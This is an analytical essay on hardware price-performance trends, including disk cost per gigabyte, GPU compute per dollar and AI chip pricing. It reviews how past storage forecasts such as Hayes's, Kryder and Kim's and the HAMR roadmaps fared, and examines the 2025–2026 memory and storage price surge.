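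Backblaze treats the shorter period from 2017 to 2022 the same way, reporting a 56% fall in its cost per gigabyte as a little over 9% a year. The compound rate is between 13 and 16% a year, depending on whether the period starts at the beginning or the end of 2017. The cost fell about 13% a year from 2009 to the end of 2017, so Backblaze's purchases show no slowdown between the two periods. However, the earlier period includes the price rise after the floods in Thailand, which lowers its average rate of decline.

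### Cheap computers, average chips and the best chip

No single price range for processors is the best value for every buyer, partly because some tasks need a powerful machine and others don't. Sandberg and Bostrom grouped McCallum's computers into classes whose prices were within a factor of ten of each other, and fitted a separate trend in MIPS per dollar to each class. The time for a tenfold improvement ranged from 4.3 to 7.1 years, and the cheapest computers improved fastest. Over 20 years, the fastest rate gives a 45,000-fold gain and the slowest gives a 660-fold gain.

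In the fit to all computers together, speed per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years. This rate combines progress within each class with a shift between classes. Cheap machines improved faster and also made up more of the later data. The speed of the computers in the list grew tenfold every 7.1 years, which implies that the typical computer became about 8% cheaper each year.

Products sold at the same time can differ in price-performance as much as products sold several years apart. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a small home-built supercomputer from 2007 that cost $48 per billion FLOP/s, when a Sun mainframe cost at least $496 per billion FLOP/s. A list that switched from mainframes to home-built clusters in its later years would show a tenfold gain from that change alone.

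Epoch AI uses a spending-weighted average for AI chips, so it doesn't have to choose a single product. At the end of 2025, the average was 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, while the best chip in the data, Google's TPU v6e, offered 3.6 trillion. At 49% growth a year, that gap equals about 2.4 years of progress, but the v6e received less than 3% of that quarter's spending.

Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays for them but Nvidia's at prices that include Nvidia's margin. If Google sold the v6e at a gross margin of 61%, a dollar would buy 1.4 trillion, the same as the average. At Nvidia's company-wide margin of about 75%, it would buy only 0.9 trillion. The figure of 3.6 trillion therefore fairly describes Google's own costs, but other companies could not buy computation at that price.

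The best chip and the average also give very different trends. The v6e entered the data in the third quarter of 2024, and no chip had beaten it by the end of 2025. Its performance per dollar rose by less than 4% in that time, and only because Epoch AI adjusts prices for inflation. The average more than doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The average is the right measure for converting the world's spending on AI chips into computing capacity. A forecast for one company should use the chips that company can get. Some buyers have had little choice. In the first quarter of 2025, customers spent $4.4 billion on the H20, which Nvidia designed mainly for export under US restrictions, even though it offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar.

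### Why AI Impacts and Epoch AI disagree

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) concluded that 32-bit speed per dollar was growing tenfold about every 17 years. Two years later, Epoch AI estimated about 8 years, although the two studies cover many of the same GPUs. Random error can't explain the gap, because the 95% confidence intervals (16.3 to 18.1 years for AI Impacts, 7.5 to 9.0 for Epoch AI) are far apart. The studies measured different things, and readers can use their other results to get from one estimate to the other in steps.

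| What the study fitted, at 32 bits | Tenfold time | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: all GPUs, 2006–2021 | 8.2 years | 33% |
| Epoch AI: best GPU of each month, 2006–2021 | 9.8 years | 26% |
| AI Impacts: cheapest GPU at launch prices, 2007–2020 | 12.5 years | 20% |
| AI Impacts: the same, from 2011 | 13.5 years | 19% |
| AI Impacts: cheap GPUs at retail prices, 2011–2020 | 17 years | 15% |

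About a third of the gap, measured in factors of ten per year, comes from following the best GPU at each date instead of all GPUs. Another third is the difference between the two studies' fits to the best GPUs at launch. The studies use different datasets and end dates. AI Impacts stopped during a pause, when it had found no GPU since 2017 that beat the record of 3 cents per billion FLOP/s. It offered a $20 reward for one, which nobody claimed. Epoch AI's data continue into 2021 and so include the next generation of GPUs.

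The later starting year accounts for about a tenth of the gap. The remaining quarter comes from replacing launch prices with the prices shops and resellers charged over time. AI Impacts had 38,138 such prices for 352 GPUs, mostly from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. As in its 2017 study, it left out the cheapest entries.

Retail prices gave slower progress even though they include discounts on older GPUs. A discount raises the growth rate only if it gets larger over time, and in early 2011 the best retail price was already somewhat below the best launch price, so the retail series had less room to fall. The slower progress also predates 2017, when demand from cryptocurrency miners pushed GPU prices up, since the data up to the end of 2016 give almost the same rate, tenfold in 16 years. AI Impacts could not fully account for the difference.

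At 16 bits the order is reversed. AI Impacts estimated a tenfold improvement in about 5 years for the multiply-and-add operations that Tensor Cores perform, while Epoch AI found 7.6 years for 16-bit speed. Epoch AI suspects that the faster rate is unreliable because AI Impacts fitted it to only nine record-setting GPUs. The arrival of Tensor Cores is probably as important in explaining the faster rate. AI Impacts estimated that Tensor Cores improved price-performance about threefold within little more than five years. Without that gain, its launch-price trend would have been tenfold in about 6.4 years instead of 4, much closer to Epoch AI's figure.

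AI Impacts preferred the 17-year estimate because retail prices are closer to what people pay. That is a good reason in a forecast about hobbyists or small laboratories, but a weak one for large AI developers, who buy in bulk. AI Impacts itself was unsure how well its prices reflected bulk purchases. Epoch AI's fit has a different weakness, since it counts every processor model equally, however few people bought it. Together, the two studies suggest that the lowest launch price for a given amount of 32-bit performance falls tenfold in roughly 10 to 13 years.

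### Launch, street, contract and rental prices

Each kind of price suits a different forecasting question.

| Price | What it measures | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The price at release, never updated | How fast are makers improving their products? |
| Street | What a shop or reseller charges for one unit today | When can a person or small laboratory afford a machine? |
| Contract | What a large buyer agrees to pay in bulk | How much hardware will a given budget buy? |
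| Rental | The charge for using a chip for an hour | What will one training run cost? |
| Total cost of ownership | Purchase, electricity, cooling, buildings and upkeep over the hardware's life | What will it cost to run computation for years? |

Launch prices are easy to compare across decades, and Our World in Data uses them for its GPU series. But they don't reflect later discounts or shortages. Del Sozzo and colleagues also call the release price of data-centre GPUs more a theoretical notion than a published number.

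Street prices are current, but a listing isn't always a price anyone can pay. In 2024 the reseller ServerPartDeals charged Kretzschmar $9.29 and $9.64 per terabyte for two versions of the same recertified 14 TB drive, which differed only in how they divide data into sectors. In November 2026 the same shop listed them at $14.64 and $30.64, rises of 58% and 218%. Both were sold out, so these rises are weak evidence of how the market moved. A refurbished 20 TB drive that was in stock had risen 150%, from $11.80 to $29.45 per terabyte.

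Contract prices are steadier than retail prices, though not always lower. Backblaze thinks it may pay a dollar or two more per drive than the best retail price, in return for a guaranteed price and 12,000 drives on a set date. Its average of $14.40 per terabyte in November 2022 lies between the $17.14 that Kretzschmar paid in a shop that August and the $11.11 he paid in a sale the following year. The main difficulty with contract prices for forecasters is secrecy. HBM, for example, has no public market, and Stanford can give only a few analysts' estimates for it.

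Advertised rental prices differ from those in completed deals. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared a transaction index at $2.74 per H100-hour with a median advertised price of $3.53, which is 29% higher. At $2.74, an H100 that cost $26,000 earns back its purchase price after about 13 months of continuous rental. This calculation overstates the profit, because the owner also pays for servers, networking and electricity, and earns nothing during idle hours.

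Rents can also change at a different rate from hardware prices. AI Impacts found that one type of cloud machine cost $1.17 an hour in April 2015 and $0.62 in October 2017, a fall of 22% a year. The falling rent of a single ageing product mostly measures how quickly that product loses value, so a forecast of training costs should follow the cheapest chip suitable for the job at each date.

### Costs after the purchase

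Running costs can change which product is cheapest per terabyte. Let S be what a data centre spends on a drive's place in a server over the drive's life, including electricity. The cost per terabyte is then (price + S) / capacity. At Betts's prices of September 2026, the 8 TB drive at $249.99 is cheaper per terabyte than the 22 TB one at $709 only if S is below about $12, which is very little for several years in a data centre. The 32 TB drive is also cheaper per terabyte than the 8 TB one if S is above about $53. Cai made the same point in 2020, when a 16 TB drive cost slightly more per gigabyte than an 8 TB one but used less space and power than two of them. The capacity with the lowest cost per terabyte is therefore usually larger for a data centre than for a home user.

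A commenter on *How rapidly are GPUs improving in price performance* objected that FLOP/s per dollar is the wrong measure, because electricity, data-centre space and salaries cost more than the hardware. For current chips, electricity costs much less than the hardware. Nvidia's B300 is rated at 1,100 watts. Running at that power for four years, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would use about $3,900 of electricity, roughly a tenth of the chip's price of about $40,000 implied by Epoch AI's figures. Cooling and buildings add more, but they would have to cost many times as much as the electricity to exceed the price of the chip.

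The electricity cost of a computation also falls faster than the chip cost. For the best Nvidia data-centre GPU of each year, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed per watt grew 55% a year, while their trends for speed and launch price imply that speed per dollar grew about 37% a year. If electricity prices stay constant, the combined cost of chips and power therefore falls somewhat faster than the cost of chips alone. Building, networking and staff costs follow their own trends, so a forecast of total cost has to estimate each separately.

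## How well forecasts from storage curves have done

People have often forecast disk price-performance by assuming that a fitted rate of improvement would continue. Most of the forecasts old enough to check were far too optimistic. Part of the error is statistical, because a trend measured over a few years is a poor guide to the next ten.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, describe the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift μ, plus a random shock:

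ln(cost next year) = ln(cost this year) + μ + shock

In an ordinary regression, a shock affects one observation and the cost then returns to the trend line, but in a random walk the shock is permanent because each year starts from where the last one ended.

To forecast t years ahead, they take the average yearly change over the last m years and extend it from the latest cost. If the shocks have variance K², the t shocks still to come contribute tK² to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong. It is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m, and extending it over t years multiplies that variance by t². The two errors are independent, so their variances add:

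error variance = K² × (t + t²/m)

For a ten-year forecast, the bracket is 10 + 100/5 = 30 with a five-year window and 10 + 100/20 = 15 with a twenty-year window. The longer window halves the variance, which reduces the typical error by about 30%. Even an endless record would leave the 10 that comes from future shocks, because past data can't predict them. Uncertainty about the trend adds more variance than those shocks when the forecast horizon is longer than the window.

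Farmer and Lafond used 20 years of disk data, in which cost fell 44% a year and K was 0.32. With a five-year window, one standard deviation of error ten years ahead is a factor of e^(0.32 × √30), or about 5.8, in either direction. A twenty-year window reduces this to about 3.5. A short window also gives a poor estimate of K. If forecasters estimate K from the same m changes, they should expect squared errors to be larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five years and 1.1 for twenty.

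Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. They forecast from past dates, using only the preceding years' data, and compared the results with what followed. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, with m = 5 and horizons of up to 20 years. Squared errors grew with the horizon roughly in proportion to t + t²/m, as predicted, but were about twice as large as the simple model implies. Shocks in neighbouring years tended to have the same sign, and including this correlation in the model accounted for the difference. Including it raises the 30 and 15 above to about 51 and 27, and the typical ten-year errors for disks to factors of about 10 and 5. However, the researchers chose the strength of the correlation to match the errors. Their estimates from the individual series gave a weaker correlation, which fitted the errors less well.

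Longer windows gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years tested in detail. For forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than predicted.

The sample probably makes extrapolation look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose full records showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster with only the early part of those records could not have known which technologies to drop. Only four of the remaining 53 are hardware such as disks and DRAM, and many are industrial chemicals, whose costs change much more slowly.

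### A 120-terabyte drive by 2012

In 2002 the science writer Brian Hayes made a forecast with m = 5 and t = 10. Disk capacity had doubled every year since 1997, which implied a thousandfold increase by about 2012, from 120 GB drives to 120 TB ones. In *Where's My Petabyte Disk Drive?*, Hayes (2016) found that the biggest drives on the consumer market held 2, 4 or 6 TB, and that a few models of 8 and 10 TB had recently appeared. Snags's summary of the original article, in *The Past and Future of the Hard Drive*, gives a horizon of 10 to 15 years, but even in 2026 the largest drive that Seagate sells in volume holds 44 TB.

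By 2016 the old trend would have reached almost 2,000 TB, about 200 times the capacity of the newest drives. For a forecast made 14 years ahead from five years of data, Farmer and Lafond's corrected model gives a typical error of about a factor of 20 for disks. Hayes's error was about 1.7 times that size on a logarithmic scale, which is large but not extraordinary. This comparison uses the noise parameter K estimated from disk costs, and capacity may be less noisy. The forecast's main flaw was that it had no error bar, and a realistic one would have been so wide that the forecast was nearly useless.

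Hayes then tried a longer baseline. Areal density had risen from about 10⁵ to 10¹² bits per square inch in 50 years, or tenfold every seven years. In *Where's My Petabyte Disk Drive?*, Hayes estimated that at that rate drives would grow from 10 TB to a petabyte (1,000 TB) in about 15 years, but wanted "big error bars" around the number. Ten years have passed, and that rate would have produced drives of about 270 TB by now, six times what Seagate sells.

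### Forty terabytes for forty dollars

Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, compared disks with the memory technologies that might replace them by 2020. They assumed that disk density would keep growing about 40% a year, and calculated that a two-platter, 2.5-inch drive would hold about 40 TB and cost about $40 in 2020. A news report, *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), gives the capacity as "more than 14 TB". Eleven years of 40% growth is a 40-fold gain, so the larger figure implies a starting capacity of about 1 TB and the smaller one about 350 GB.

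The price forecast was even bolder than the density forecast. According to the same report, a typical 500 GB drive cost about $100 in 2009, or $200 per terabyte. Reaching $1 per terabyte by 2020 would take a 200-fold improvement, or 62% a year. Denser platters would account for only a factor of 40. The rest came from assuming a cheaper drive and from comparing an ordinary drive in 2009 with a larger one in 2020.

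By 2014 the forecast was already out of reach. The Register (2014) reported that most 2.5-inch drives held 500 GB per platter, while the forecast required 20 TB per platter by 2020. Meeting it would have taken a 40-fold increase in six years, or about 85% a year. In Cai's Newegg listings from December 2020, $40 bought at most 1 TB, and the lowest price per terabyte was $19. Even the 14 TB version of the forecast implied a price below $3 per terabyte.

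Kryder and Kim's main conclusion held up much better than the rate of improvement they assumed. They expected solid-state memory to struggle to match disks on cost per terabyte in 2020, and it did. Flash cost nearly ten times as much per gigabyte as disk in 2009 and about eight times as much in 2016. A comparison between two technologies can still be right when the assumed rate is far too high, if both technologies fall short of it.

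### Roadmaps and a late technology

Disk makers' forecasts were no better than those of outsiders, even though the makers know more about their own products. A Seagate roadmap from 2008 showed heat-assisted recording (HAMR) taking over in 2009 and bit-patterned media, in which each bit has its own tiny magnetic island, arriving in 2013. Rosenthal's *Dr. Pangloss loves technology roadmaps* (2016) tracks how the dates moved after that. In 2013 Seagate projected HAMR for 2014, and in 2016 it projected HAMR for 2017. Bit-patterned media was five years away in the 2008 roadmap and was still five years away in a later projection.

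HAMR's expected release date continued to slip. iNEMI (2017), an electronics industry group, remarked that HAMR "keeps getting pushed out" and gave 2018 or 2019 as the new date. The Register (2018) reported that Seagate planned to introduce it in 2020. Tom's Hardware's *60TB hard drives arriving in 2028 according to industry roadmap* dates its arrival to 2024.

| Forecast made in | Expected arrival | Expected wait | Actual wait |
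|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2009 | 1 year | 16 years |
| 2013 | 2014 | 1 year | 11 years |
| 2016 | 2017 | 1 year | 8 years |
| 2017 | 2018 or 2019 | 1–2 years | 7 years |
| 2018 | 2020 | 2 years | 6 years |

The expected wait hardly changed in ten years, so by 2016 the record of earlier dates was better evidence of the actual wait than the latest date. Rosenthal attributes the delays to the growing cost and difficulty of turning a demonstration into a product as a technology approaches its physical limits. Western Digital's date slipped too. In 2013 the company was expected to have HAMR drives in 2016, and it now plans volume shipments for the first half of 2027.

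The industry based its projected growth rates on these dates. CDRinfo reported that the Advanced Storage Technology Consortium (ASTC), which coordinated research among disk companies, expected HAMR to raise density growth to 30% a year by 2017. According to Computerworld, the roadmap's target for 2025 was 100 TB drives and an increase in density from 0.86 trillion to 10 trillion bits per square inch. The industry was still using this roadmap for planning in 2016. Trantham (2016) proposed using it to scale up an 8 TB Seagate drive with six disks and a density of 802 billion bits per square inch. At 10 trillion bits per square inch, the same drive would hold about 100 TB, or nearly 17 TB per disk.

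Seagate's disks of 2026 hold 4.4 TB each. Capacity per disk has grown about 13% a year since Trantham's example, less than half the planned rate. Tom's Hardware describes a more recent roadmap from the engineering society IEEE that moves the 100 TB drive to 2037. The roadmap lists 40 TB drives for 2025 and 60 TB drives for 2028. Steady growth between those points would give about 46 TB in 2026, so Seagate's 44 TB drive is nearly on schedule.

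### A cent per gigabyte by mid-2025

In November 2022, Backblaze was paying 1.44 cents per gigabyte and went "out on a limb" to forecast that 22 or 24 TB drives would reach one cent per gigabyte by mid-2025. The forecast was for a stable retail price for a new drive, excluding sales. Prices would have to fall about 13% a year to reach it, close to the 14% a year by which Backblaze's own costs had fallen since 2009.

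Backblaze's forecast probably failed, narrowly at first and then badly. Kretzschmar paid 1.25 cents per gigabyte for a new 20 TB drive in November 2024. By late April 2026 the cheapest new drive that ListOfDisks highlighted cost 1.88 cents per gigabyte, and Newegg's lowest price in September was 3.1 cents. Recertified drives sold for less than a cent per gigabyte in 2024, but they are used and have a different risk of failure. Of all these forecasts, Backblaze's assumed the most modest rate of price decline over the shortest horizon, but it still failed when prices rose generally.

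### Why the forecasts missed

The table compares the assumed and actual rates. The actual rates are for density or capacity, except in the last row, where they are for capacity per dollar.

| Forecast | Window or basis | Assumed yearly growth | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes, 2002 | 1997–2002 | 100% | 37%, 2002–2016 |
| Hayes, 2016 | previous 50 years | 39% | 16%, 2016–2026 |
| Kryder and Kim, 2009 | pace at the time | 40% | 14%, 2008–2016 |
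| ASTC roadmap | arrival of HAMR in 2017 | 30% | 14%, 2017–2026 |
| Backblaze, 2022 | close to its 2009–2022 rate | 15% | negative by 2026 |

Much of Hayes's first error came from using a window of only five years. Those years fell within a surge that he later attributed to more sensitive read heads and a new orientation of the bits. When the surge ended, growth returned to its pace in the 1970s and 1980s. Grochowski and Halem (2003), writing in IBM's journal, expected growth to decline eventually as heads and disks became harder to make, but they did not say when, which makes their warning hard to use in a forecast.

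Window length cannot explain all of the forecast error. In 2009, a forecaster extending the 20-year trend in Farmer and Lafond's disk data would have predicted that Backblaze's cost per gigabyte would fall about 3,000-fold by November 2022, but it fell eightfold. Even in the corrected model, that miss is nearly three times the typical error, and the chance of one so large is about 1%. The 2010s are therefore better treated as a change in the trend than as a run of bad luck. However, one or two such changes among 53 technologies are unsurprising, and people discuss disks because their trend broke.

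The late arrival of HAMR is the best-supported explanation for that change. Ordinary perpendicular recording was nearing its density limit, and HAMR, its replacement, came about 15 years after the date on Seagate's roadmap. This explains why density grew slowly, and so why both the ASTC roadmap and Kryder and Kim's assumption failed.

Demand for disks weakened during the same years. According to StorageNewsletter, consumer PCs had provided most of the sales volume, and data-centre models followed two or three years later with the same technology. Once phones and laptops moved to flash, disk shipments fell about 9% a year from their 2010 peak. Cloud storage and streaming, which Hayes had not foreseen, also let people keep fewer files at home. The effects of weak demand and late technology are hard to separate, because falling sales might delay an expensive technology.

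The evidence on competition is thinner. Mergers left three disk makers, which could then have kept more of the savings as profit. But Backblaze's costs kept falling after the mergers, and the company points out that nobody can know what it would have paid without them. Fewer competitors would affect prices more directly than density, so competition matters much more for the forecasts in dollars than for Hayes's or the ASTC's.

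Price shocks, such as the 2026 rise and the one caused by the 2011 floods, also affect only the forecasts in dollars, but in a random walk model they shift every later forecast.

### Where simple trends did better

Extrapolation is better than these failures suggest, because the alternatives often failed too. In 2017 Backblaze declared that the race to the bottom in disk prices was over, implying that costs could not fall much further, but they fell 56% in the next five years. Extending the 13% yearly fall of 2009 to 2017 would have given about 1.7 cents per gigabyte in November 2022, when Backblaze paid 1.44 cents.

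The ASTC roadmap was also less accurate than an extrapolation of past growth. Fontana and colleagues measured density growth of 14% a year for 2008 to 2016. Starting from the 1.33 TB per disk in Trantham's example, that rate gives 4.9 TB in 2026, close to the actual 4.4 TB. Their slower rate for 2013 to 2016, 7% a year, would have given only 2.6 TB, so the choice of period still matters. But both extrapolations come far closer than the roadmap, and iNEMI's 2017 growth target of about 15% a year was nearly right.

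Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made the comparison more systematically for energy technologies. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* checks experts' estimates and statistical models' forecasts against costs in 2019. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs* reports that the models' central estimates were closer for five of the six technologies, over horizons of at most ten years. The models' ranges were also much more likely to contain the actual cost. Both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology, whereas forecasts for disks have usually overestimated it, so forecasters can't apply the same correction to every technology.

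Experts may be more useful for classifying technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then match those ratings to the rates at which similar technologies became cheaper. For solar and wind power, 83 to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

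Disks also offer an example of accurate expert judgement. In 2016 Rosenthal correctly doubted both the 30% growth rate and a SanDisk executive's claim that flash would "very soon" be cheaper than disk. He gave physical and economic reasons, but he also gave more weight to the recent record of slow growth and missed dates than the roadmap did.

Forecasts based on cumulative production have had similar errors to those based on time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found that the law forecast slightly better than a plain time trend. But production tends to grow exponentially, which makes the two methods nearly equivalent. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two methods' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size.

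### Which causes apply to processors

Short windows are at least as risky for forecasts of AI chips as for forecasts of disks. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year comes from three years of data. With yearly observations, m = 3 and t = 10, the bracket in Farmer and Lafond's formula would be about 43, compared with 15 for a twenty-year window.

Processors also depend on technologies that might come late, but a sudden stall is less likely because they have had more ways to improve. Disk density came to depend on a single replacement for perpendicular recording, while chip designers could turn to parallel circuits, Tensor Cores and shorter number formats. Some of those gains cannot be repeated, however.

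Limited competition could cause errors in forecasts for AI chips too, but they would be smaller than Hayes's error, because even if Nvidia sold its chips at cost, a buyer would get only four times as much compute for the same money.

Disks have lost their mass market, but AI accelerators so far have not. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, which gives it more money to spend on new designs. If spending on AI fell, development costs would be spread over fewer chips, which would start to slow accelerators as it slowed disks. Processors have no equivalent of the superparamagnetic limit or the cost of motors and platters. However, a memory shortage can raise the price of both computation and storage.

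## When shortages push prices up

Memory and storage prices have risen several-fold since mid-2025, although the cost of the materials, labour and machinery needed to make the chips and disks has not. Market price is what buyers will pay for the quantity on sale. Competition usually keeps it fairly close to production cost, which makes a price series a reasonable record of technical progress. During a shortage, however, prices mostly reflect how badly buyers want the product.

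### Why price and cost part

Memory makers can't respond quickly to a surge in demand. PC Gamer lists new SK Hynix and Samsung plants due in 2028, and a Micron DRAM factory in New York that won't reach full production until 2030. In the meantime output can grow only modestly, so prices have to rise until enough buyers cut back or drop out.

The size of the rise depends on how easily buyers can do without. Suppose they would take a quantity D at the old price, factories can supply only S, and each 1% increase in price cuts purchases by about e%. The price then rises by a factor of

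(D/S)^(1/e)

Wccftech's *Memory Makers Will Only Meet 60% of DRAM Demand Through 2027* reports a Nikkei Asia estimate that implies a D/S of about 1/0.6, or 1.67. If e is 1, the price rises 67%. If e is 0.3, because memory is a small part of what buyers are building and they can't build it without memory, the price rises to 5.5 times its original level.

When a shortage raises prices, most of the extra revenue becomes profit. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) projects about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM for Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron between 2026 and 2028. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) raised its forecast of the year's memory sales from $552 billion to $889 billion in a single revision. Factories can't raise their output by 61% between two forecasts, so nearly all of the increase must come from higher prices.

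### The Thai floods of October 2011

The damage to disk factories caused a worldwide shortage. In September, Backblaze paid about $130 for a 3 TB Hitachi drive, or 4.4 cents per gigabyte. In November the same model cost $249 and was hard to find, and within months it was no longer available.

Backblaze's average cost rose less, to a peak of 6.4 cents per gigabyte. The company switched to other makers, removed disks from external drives sold in shops, and asked friends and customers to buy drives on its behalf. Over two years it spent $2.31 million, 30% more than the $1.78 million it would have spent if the old price trend had continued. Buying its usual drives would have cost $2.92 million, or 64% more than the trend, and an index that followed a single drive model would have shown that larger increase.

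Industry commentators had predicted a recovery within three months to a year. Backblaze did not pay 4.4 cents again until September 2013.

After the floods, prices returned to their earlier level but then declined more slowly than before. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell about 30% a year from the start of 2009 to September 2011, and only about 11% a year from September 2013 to November 2022. If the 30% rate had continued, the company would have paid about 0.08 cents per gigabyte in November 2022. It paid 1.44 cents, about 18 times as much. The two years without a net decline account for a factor of two, and the slower decline afterwards for a factor of almost nine. These factors are rough because the earlier rate comes from less than three years of purchases. Still, the floods can plausibly explain only the factor of two, and the late arrival of HAMR is a better explanation for the rest.

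### Prices in 2025 and 2026

The current shortage began with a surge in demand rather than a loss of factories. Counterpoint, another market research firm, expected DRAM output to grow 26% in 2026 and NAND output 24%, according to PC Gamer's *'There is no scenario where memory prices correct in the second half'*. But demand from AI data centres grew faster.

Large buyers typically renegotiate their memory contracts every quarter. Notebookcheck reports that the contract price of a standard DDR4 chip (an older type of DRAM) rose for eleven straight months from April 2025. The table shows how contract prices changed in each quarter of 2026. The first DRAM figure comes from Consumer Reports. The later ones are press estimates that TrendForce relayed, as reported in Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). TrendForce's own DRAM forecasts were much lower, according to TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受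 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026) for the third quarter and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) for the fourth. All the NAND figures are TrendForce's.

| Quarter of 2026 | DRAM contract price | NAND contract price |
|---|---|---|
| First | up to +98% | +55–60% |
| Second | about +80% | +70–75% |
| Third | +13–18% (TrendForce forecast) or about +40% (press) | +10–15% |
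| Fourth | +10–15% (TrendForce forecast) or about +20% (press) | +15–20% |

Compounded over the year, the NAND price changes amount to a 3.3- to 3.9-fold rise. The DRAM changes amount to at most a 4.4-fold rise using TrendForce's lowest forecasts and a sixfold rise using the press estimates. Both sets of figures show the increases slowing.

Prices for individual devices rose by similar amounts. The memory prices below come from Tom's Hardware's *One year into the AI-induced RAM apocalypse* (2026). The data-centre drive prices come from an index by the storage vendor VDURA, which Tom's Hardware reported in *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*. The consumer disk is the one Kretzschmar bought in 2024.

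| Product | Earlier price | Later price | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 GB DDR5 memory kit, retail | $90 on sale, July 2025 | $459, July 2026 | 5.1 |
| 32 GB DDR4 memory kit, retail | $48, mid-2025 | about $200, July 2026 | 4.2 |
| 20 TB consumer disk, retail | $249.99, November 2024 | $549.99, November 2026 | 2.2 |
| 30 TB data-centre SSD | $3,460, mid-2025 | $22,600, August 2026 | 6.5 |
| 30 TB data-centre disk | $495, mid-2025 | $1,216, August 2026 | 2.5 |

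The first row starts from a sale price. Measured from the kit's regular price of $119, the rise is 3.9-fold.

Contract and retail prices can differ widely even for one type of memory. The one-gigabyte DDR4 chip in Notebookcheck's report reached a record contract price of $25 in August. The DDR4 kit in the table cost about $6 per gigabyte at retail, possibly because shops were still selling stock bought earlier. Memory and SSD prices don't always move together either. Tom's Hardware reported that German retail memory prices eased in March while SSD prices kept climbing.

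Average selling prices have a different flaw, which is that they can fall even when the price per gigabyte does not. The Swiss retailer Digitec saw its average price for DDR5 memory dip after the initial surge, but only because customers had switched to smaller kits.

### Back to 2007, 2008 or 2011

Lemire's August 2026 comparison put memory prices back at their 2007 levels, and he said he could not recall a similar reversal. Tom's Hardware's *Scientist says RAM pricing has reverted to normalized 2007 levels* checked the comparison against Stanford's dataset. DDR5 then cost $11.41 to $13.28 per gigabyte, a price last seen in 2008 in nominal dollars. In constant 2024 dollars, the price matches 2011 levels instead, because $12 in 2008 is worth about $17 in 2024 dollars.

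The shortage has reversed 15 to 19 years of falling prices, depending on the data and the adjustment. Stanford tracks the cheapest retail listings, so the comparison applies to someone buying memory for a home computer.

### Capacity diverted and sold ahead

DRAM for computers and phones is scarce partly because its makers are producing HBM instead. Willison (2026), in *The memory shortage is causing a repricing of consumer electronics*, summarises an explanation by the writer David Oks. The three large manufacturers can process a limited number of wafers, which they must divide between ordinary DRAM, phone memory and HBM. Until recently HBM took 2% of the wafers, and Oks expected its share to reach 20% by the end of 2026. If the total stayed fixed, the share left for ordinary DRAM and phone memory would fall from 98% to 80%, a cut of 18%.

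According to Consumer Reports, HBM supply is only about half of demand. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to focus on larger customers.

Seagate and Western Digital have told investors that their data-centre hard disks are sold out through 2027. *Could Seagate follow Micron?* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 90% of Seagate's capacity goes to enterprise customers, some of whom are already trying to secure drives for 2029. Contract prices for disks had risen for five quarters in a row by June 2026, according to a Nikkei report cited in TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026).

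Flash prices rose faster than disk prices. In VDURA's index, a terabyte on a data-centre SSD cost 7 times as much as on disk in mid-2025, close to the ratio of 8 in 2016. The ratio peaked at 23.2 in the first quarter of 2026 and had fallen to 18.6 by August. At August prices, a 25-petabyte system would cost $51.6 million with flash alone and $12.9 million with a mix of flash and disks.

The exact ratios may be unreliable, because VDURA sells such mixed systems and in June raised its figure for the first-quarter SSD price from $10,950 to $17,500. Its disk price is also about $41 per terabyte, while Seagate's average for data-centre customers was about $17 in July to September. The largest buyers evidently pay far less than the index price for disks, and perhaps for SSDs as well.

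### What it does to accelerators

The shortage has raised the price that accelerator makers pay for memory. Accelerators are therefore more expensive to produce, even though the memory inside them costs no more to make.

Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of component spending on AI chips by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The share could have been anywhere from 42% to 62% at the start and from 54% to 73% at the end, but reaching those limits would require every component's cost to be at the extreme that moves the share furthest. Annual spending on HBM grew from about $12 billion to $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains that these figures cover only the accelerator and exclude the host processors, storage and networking of a complete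 system. They therefore omit the ordinary DRAM and SSDs whose prices have soared.

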